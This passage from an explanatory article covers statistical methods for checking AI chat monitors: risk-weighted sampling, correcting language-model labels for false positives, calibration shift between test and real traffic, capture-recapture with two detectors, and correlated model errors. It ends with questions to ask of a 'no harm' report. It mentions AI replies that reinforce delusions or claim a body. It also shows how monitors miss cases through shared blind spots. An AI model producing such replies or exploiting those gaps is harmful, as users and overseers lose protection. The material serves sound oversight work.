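For the same amount of labelling, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. If the risk score is poor, the estimate is still correct on average but becomes erratic. If the woman's conversation has a low score and a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection, it will probably not be sampled, but if it is, it adds 10,000 to the estimate. In the researchers' simulation, relying too heavily on the score made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as relying on it moderately.

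Pinterest also has a language model label the sample, and people check part of its work. This makes daily measurement affordable, but the model's false positives can swamp a rare harm. With a true rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model reports:

measured rate = 90% × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%

About half of the harm it reports isn't there. The overseer can correct for this by reversing the formula:

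true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimated false positive rate, though. If the false positive rate is 0.15%, the same measurement implies a true rate of about 0.04%. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, about 99% of the model's positives would be false.

A reviewer could read only those positives, about 300 conversations in a sample of 300,000. But if the model wrongly classifies the two drugs as safe together, it won't select the woman's conversation and the reviewer will never see it.

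User reports are not a good substitute for sampling. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the measured rate of violations and the user reports that Pinterest had confirmed.

### Trying the monitor on public conversations

An overseer who can't read users' conversations can run the monitor on a public collection such as WildChat. Anyone may read these conversations, so people can label a random sample and calculate the monitor's precision and recall. Most of the work is in the labelling. But the monitor may behave differently on these conversations than on those from the overseer's own service.

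Anthropic's staff refine a question over several weeks, but the outside researchers in its 2026 pilot couldn't do so because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use. For instance, a question about the user's goal might work for a request for a poem but fail for a three-hour programming session with several goals.

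Anthropic's guidance on interpreting clusters can help a careful researcher doubt a category, but it doesn't help them correct it. The company is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance.

Akpinar and colleagues, who built the detector for psychological risk factors described earlier, propose testing monitors without routinely reading user traffic. Companies often check a detector by inspecting what it flags, which exposes private conversations. The researchers instead used artificial conversations designed to make AI models show the eight behaviours their detector looks for. A language model labelled 47,062 responses, and a person who checked 2,959 of the labels agreed with 92.4% of them.

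The detector's recall of 0.76 comes from these artificial conversations, so it isn't an estimate for real users. The researchers also tried the detector on real conversations from other collections, but there they checked only flagged responses. They therefore couldn't calculate recall, for the same reason that a provider can't calculate it from its own flags. They could still compare precision:

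| Collection | Simple classifier alone | Classifier plus a language model's check |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial test conversations | 76% | 86% |
| Public examples from chats with signs of delusion | 66% | 97% |
| Conversations with the companion chatbot Replika | 38% | 76% |

The Replika figures are rough because they rest on 100 hand-checked flags. Role-play may explain some of the difficulty. The artificial conversations excluded it, but Replika's replies often describe physical actions between asterisks. A language model working alone flagged 26.7% of Replika's responses for claiming a physical body, and Akpinar and colleagues couldn't tell how many of those were role-played actions.

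They also warn against assuming that a detector's calibration will carry over to real traffic. A detector is well calibrated if, among the responses it scores at 80%, about 80% really show the behaviour. Suppose a provider calibrates one on test data in which 20% of responses are harmful. There, a score of 80% means that the evidence has raised the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a factor of 16. If only one response in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the same evidence gives:

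odds = 16 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.016

The true probability is then about 1.6%, although the detector still reports 80%. A provider that opens every conversation scoring above 50% would therefore open many more harmless ones than it expected. Recalibrating requires labelled examples from real traffic, so someone may still have to read a small sample.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. An overseer can do something similar with two detectors, once reviewers have confirmed which flags are correct.

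Suppose the first detector finds 60 harmful conversations, the second finds 50, and 30 are in both sets. The first has caught 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all harmful conversations, its 60 cases are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases out of an estimated 100, so they missed about 20. This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. The formulas in *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which applies this method to disease records, give a total of about 99, with a 95% range of 84 to 115. The detectors could therefore have missed anywhere from 4 to 35 cases.

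This method doesn't require anyone to read unflagged conversations, but the two detectors must be independent. Suppose there are 200 harmful conversations, both detectors process the same interaction summaries, and the summaries of 100 harmful conversations leave out the decisive detail. Neither detector can find those 100. Among the other 100, the detectors again find 60 and 50, with 30 in common. The overseer gets the same estimate of 100 harmful conversations and concludes that the detectors missed 20 and have a combined recall of 80%, when they actually missed 120 and have a combined recall of 40%.

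Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of cases in Belgium in 2012, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists. The microbiologists also had to report cases by law, so a patient on one list was probably more likely to be on the other. The study warns that this would make the estimated total number of cases too low and make reporting look more complete than it was. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because two aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other.

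Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the rate of choosing the same wrong answer when both were wrong was 87%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. None of these studies tested harm detection, but they make it risky to assume that two models will miss different cases.

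Giving the detectors different evidence reduces shared mistakes, but it can lead to an overestimate if they then mostly detect different harms. If one mostly finds spam networks and the other mostly finds requests about explosives, they might have only 5 cases in common, and the formula would give a total of 600. The overseer should therefore estimate each kind of harm separately.

A random sample can replace one of the detectors, which guarantees independence whatever the other detector tends to miss. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, used this approach to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta, combining hospital reports with a random sample of 200 patients. The simplest version of their estimate is:

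total = cases the monitor found + (cases only the sample found ÷ share sampled)

If a monitor finds 80 cases and a random 10% of all conversations contains two that it missed, it missed an estimated 2 ÷ 10% = 20 cases, for an estimated total of 100. But 10% of 10 million conversations is a million, so the overseer again has to choose between reading a great many conversations and accepting a very uncertain estimate.

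### Questions to ask when an overseer reports no harm

- Which harms did the overseer look for, and could the signal have revealed them? A count of health conversations can't rule out dangerous medical advice.
- How many unflagged conversations did a qualified person read, and were they chosen at random? If none was harmful, divide 3 by that number and multiply by the total number of unflagged conversations to see how many harmful ones could remain.
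- What share of planted cases did the monitor catch, including subtle ones and ones on older accounts?
- Did anyone test the monitor on traffic like the traffic it now processes?
- If two monitors agree, do they use the same summaries or similar models?
- Which conversations did the monitor never process, such as those of customers with zero data retention?
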